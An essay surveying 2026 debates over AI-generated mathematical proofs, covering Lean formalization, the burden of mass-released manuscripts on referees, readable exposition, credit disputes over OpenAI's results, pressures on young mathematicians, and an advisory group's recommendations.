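The main objection to mass generation predates language models. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and they become more confident in it if it survives. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were criticising the movement to prove computer programs correct by formal logic. They thought nobody would want to read such proofs, so the social process would never start.

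DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to the October release. A manuscript now takes almost no effort to produce, but an expert needs as long as ever to read one. If each of the 722 manuscripts takes one expert a week, reading them all would take about 14 years of expert time. The few available readers have less time for the worthwhile manuscripts because of the rest, which is why DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution.

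These mathematicians don't think Lean solves the problem, partly because someone has to get the definitions right. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters count vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians argued over counterexamples for about a century before they settled which solids the formula covers. Nobody has argued like this over the definitions in a new Lean file. The audits of the October code support the worry about definitions, but DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, since Lean's kernel accepted the Riemann proof on the day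 of its release.

DeMillo and Lipton also point out that anyone who trusts a Lean proof is trusting the kernel, the compiler and the operating system underneath. One fault could let a false lemma into a shared library, and any statement could then be proved from it. The fake Collatz disproof shows that kernel faults do occur. But DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to blame the failure of the second kernel, nanoda, on blind spots it shared with the official one. Its bug was unrelated. The damage would also be easier to undo than they suggest, because anyone can recheck a whole library with a corrected kernel much faster than referees could recheck the printed literature.

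Their last objection applies even if the definitions and the software are perfect. Someone who has only an unreadable proof learns only that the theorem is true, and gains no technique to use elsewhere. Their proposed test is that a company with an important theorem should send somebody to present it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost any reasonable abstract. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, similarly suggests that nobody should publish a result unless the authors can give a clear, expert talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even if Lean has accepted it.

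The Riemann proof would have failed Tao's test in November, because Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it. It still started the kind of conversation that DeMillo and Lipton value, as the crowded Cambridge lecture showed.

### Does a filter save readers' time?

One reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that a sound filter protects the attention they want to protect, because nobody has to read what it rejects. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a case from personal experience. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and sent a long proof to a number theory journal. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Whether one can be made from nine different squares is a well-known open problem.

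The reviewer spent only the time needed to write a short note, which advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean with AI coding agents. The reviewer did not look for the mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to hunt for it. Fukui had never written any Lean, but worked on the formalization over the following months. Lean accepted the earlier steps. To formalize the last one, Fukui had to write out a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and found that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

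Fukui concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about which steps would remain social. A kernel can now check the proof, but people still have to choose the formal statement beforehand and understand the theorem afterwards. Fukui also doubts that the old social filter was as good as its defenders assume. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, for instance, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Nobody had checked it in detail, because people trusted him.

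Formal verification saves less time when only part of a release is formalized. If an expert needs 40 hours to referee an average October manuscript and one hour to check a formal statement, refereeing the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals would take about 29,000 hours. Relying on Lean for the 300 formalized main results would cut this to about 17,000 hours, and formalizing everything would cut it to 719. The times per manuscript and per statement are guesses, and a statement with long definitions can take far more than an hour to check. These totals cover only checking, and anyone who wants to use a method still has to understand it.

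Lean can also save an author's attention. Mitchell Taylor, whose training in Lean was one short course, works on papers of over 100 pages about differential equations. These papers typically have five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end, which makes writing them stressful. Taylor has each part checked in Lean as a "checkpoint" and can then take bigger risks with the next. Two of Taylor's joint papers were in Lean within a month of the first attempt in February, and more than a dozen colleagues have since verified their own papers. Taylor is an enthusiast, and the setting is favourable because authors who check their own papers know what the statements should mean and can explain the proofs.

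### Can people reuse the code?

A second reply is that formal mathematics is valuable in itself because people and programs can search it and build on it. Seven experts in formalization tested this claim against their own experience. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it.

In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and discarded it. They then wrote a new version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof to have little lasting value either. Mathematicians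 did not seriously doubt either theorem, so only the usefulness of the code could justify formalizing them.

The Riemann code has been more useful as raw material for a shorter proof. According to Fukui, a version that appeared five days after the release proves the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. Lean made the rewriting safe, because a change that breaks the proof will not compile. But shortening the proof does not by itself make it a library that people can use for other theorems.

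David Muñoz-Lahoz, from Taylor's circle, used AI to build such a library for the theory of Banach lattices, a branch of analysis. He had the core of the theory in place within two months, then taught others in the field to contribute. These specialists needed the library for their own papers, so they had a reason to choose definitions that would work in later proofs.

Avigad and colleagues would like to see almost all of mathematics formalized eventually, but warn that a hasty attempt could waste millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses, discourage good research, and make a second attempt hard to start. They think a bad formalization of known results is worse than none.

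A bad version can be worse than none because it removes the credit for making a good one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a similar experience that did not involve AI. The best theorem of his career appeared only as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He hoped that a younger mathematician would write up the proof, but later realised that claiming the result had destroyed the incentive to write it up.

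Avigad and colleagues propose a coordinated effort whose main product would be a large, high-quality library. AI systems would write formal proofs as they work, and the Lean compiler would immediately reject faulty reasoning. Researchers could then use the library to generalise results, compare fields and improve definitions. Avigad and colleagues cite OpenAI's unit-distance result from May as an example of work done well, because it contributed to understanding and mathematicians then built on it.

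### Can AI write the explanation?

A model can presumably write a readable version of an unreadable formal proof. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) compares an ordinary proof to directions such as "go down this street and turn left", and a Lean proof to an instruction to lift your left foot, move it six inches and avoid the pebble. Someone who followed the Lean instructions exactly would arrive without having learned the route, so the readable version has to explain it.

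The results so far are mixed. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof takes the hardest part for granted. Avigad and colleagues found most of the October write-ups impenetrable. Tao reports that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length but cover the new ideas too briefly. Referees in the June round of First Proof made the same complaint.

Models will probably get better at exposition, but Tao thinks it can become too smooth. In a proof written by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often marks the place where the author struggled, and readers learn to slow down there. A polished text can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones. Even if a model writes a clear account of a formal proof, a person or another model has to judge whether the account is accurate, because a proof assistant's kernel checks only the formal proof.

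In July 2026 an AI-generated counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which said that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. This determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). To check a counterexample, it is enough to confirm that its determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different points land in the same place. Goldberg notes that anyone can check this one in a few lines, but that it teaches mathematicians almost nothing.

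Lehalle (2026) argues in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that a conventional paper conveys a checked statement, but also why the author chose the problem and how they reasoned towards the result. Lehalle thinks that journals judge most papers more on these last two things than on correctness alone, and that machine-generated formal scripts convey neither.

### Theorems as a currency

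Bessis thinks the profession was rewarding the wrong thing before AI arrived. In an unpublished preprint on Garside theory, a small area of algebra, Bessis proved a theorem whose proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. A 700-page book by others later included those definitions, but Bessis gained a reputation by using one of them to solve a classical problem. According to Bessis, the profession's unwritten rules are that definitions are worth nothing, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

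In this "theorem economy", a hard theorem was evidence that its author had understood something new. That evidence is much weaker once a machine can produce the theorem. Claude Opus 4.8 settled open conjectures about integer sequences for about $10 each, so a hiring committee can now learn little about a candidate from a list of settled conjectures. The work of finding good concepts may be largely unaffected, but the profession has few ways to reward it. Bessis therefore subtitled the essay "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

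Tao explains the same change through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Solving problems used to go together with developing techniques, training students and writing textbooks, so mathematicians could reward solutions and expect the rest to follow. AI systems can now solve problems without doing the other work. Proofs then pile up at each later stage, waiting for somebody to check them, write them up, digest them and work them into the standard theory. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and textbooks.

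### Problems for young mathematicians

Goldberg did not believe that AI could solve major problems until seeing it happen at the end of July 2026. Goldberg reports that by late September, one prompt was sometimes enough to solve problems that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve. The prompt would name the problem and perhaps some papers to build on, and include instructions to keep trying, check the work, and produce a Lean certificate and a paper.

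Goldberg worries mainly about students, because mathematicians with permanent jobs can keep trying to understand things. Students learn by solving problems, and the profession judges them by the problems they solve. Any problem a student could solve in four years may take next month's model a few minutes, while problems the models can't solve may take decades. Goldberg predicts that AI will dominate problem-solving for about 20 years, and that mathematics will then need people with new ideas, but nobody will have trained them.

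The prediction about 20 years is a guess, and Goldberg's belief that AI may never supply the key ideas is open to doubt. But the trials support the description of the squeeze on students. First Proof's problems come from mathematicians' own research, and ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten in October. GPT-6 Astra struggled with the Erdős conjectures that Bloom chose for their difficulty, but few supervisors would give a student problems that hard.

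Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the company Axiom, gave at Berkeley two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that the profession they were entering might not exist. The audience reacted angrily and interrupted almost every slide with questions.

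### Credit for ideas

OpenAI's ten results from August led to a dispute about credit. The company first announced that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Howlett reported on 6 August, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that mathematicians disputed this for two of the ten.

One of the two improves the best estimate of how densely spheres can fill very high-dimensional space. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University says that the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and that it presents this argument as new. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. The other is the proof that finite permutations cannot approximate certain infinite groups. Its key step combines ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers co-written by Andreas Thom, who nevertheless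 called the new proof creative.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed the announcement, which now says that the ten results solve or substantially advance long-standing open problems. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports that the company had also stated that attribution must be honest. The new wording corrects the claim about a decade without progress but doesn't address Miller's complaint about the proof.

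Lean accepted all ten results, and would have with or without the citations. An author can credit Miller in a comment, but the kernel doesn't check comments. Lean records which library theorems a proof uses, so it would show the use of Miller's argument if that argument were already in Mathlib and the proof called it by name. If a model writes out the argument afresh, that record won't show the connection. The `exact?` command can't recognise an old idea inside a new proof.

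Whether a missing citation is misconduct also depends on what the author knew. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard saw uncredited ideas in the May unit-distance proof and told Scientific American that anyone who knew the earlier results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. It is hard to say what a model "knew" when it wrote a step. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, makes human authors who use automated tools responsible for searching for the sources of the ideas and stating openly when they can't find them.

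Credit can also depend on timing. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof about fluid equations on 22 August, after about a year of work, and then tried to turn the machine's arguments into readable papers. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and announced its Navier–Stokes proof a week later. The two sides disagree about their private conversations, but the dates show that mathematicians can risk losing credit if they delay an announcement to make a proof readable.

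### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external board, and they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members receive no payment and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality.

The group published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the October release. It wants mathematicians who fully understand a result to follow the usual path of preprint, journal and talks. The table compares its main requests for results that nobody yet understands with what OpenAI did.

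| Request | October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | OpenAI released results from about 4,000 problems tried on an unreleased model |
| Credit related ideas and write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Avigad and colleagues found most write-ups impenetrable |
| Use a scholarly archive that no AI lab controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and promised to keep earlier versions public |
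| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and an average computing figure |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones are formalized | OpenAI reports Lean proofs of 300 main results out of 719 |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | The approximate total, without a list of the failures |

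OpenAI came closest to following the advice on formalization and on keeping a record of changes. A week was little time to rewrite hundreds of papers, and some of the computing was done before the advice appeared. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, reports that the model had already solved more than 100 open problems. But the company had the prompts and the list of failures, and publishing them would have taken far less work than rewriting the papers.

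The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) condemned OpenAI the day after the release for ignoring the group's opening request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Capucci (2026), by contrast, welcomed AGMAI's advice, including its point that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

AGMAI also wants AI labs to pay for the work of understanding their results, and existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money. Under this plan, a lab that releases results in bulk would pay for some of the work that DeMillo and Lipton say falls on readers.

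Mathematicians met twice in late October to discuss their response. Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened one meeting at the Royal Society in London, with a full lecture hall and over 750 people online. Green opened it by saying that a golden age of mathematics was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026).

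The other meeting, at Harvard, brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward, put students and early-career mathematicians first, and let subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries. It says departments can use some of its advice on hiring and review immediately, but that many of the changes may temporarily give faculty more work.
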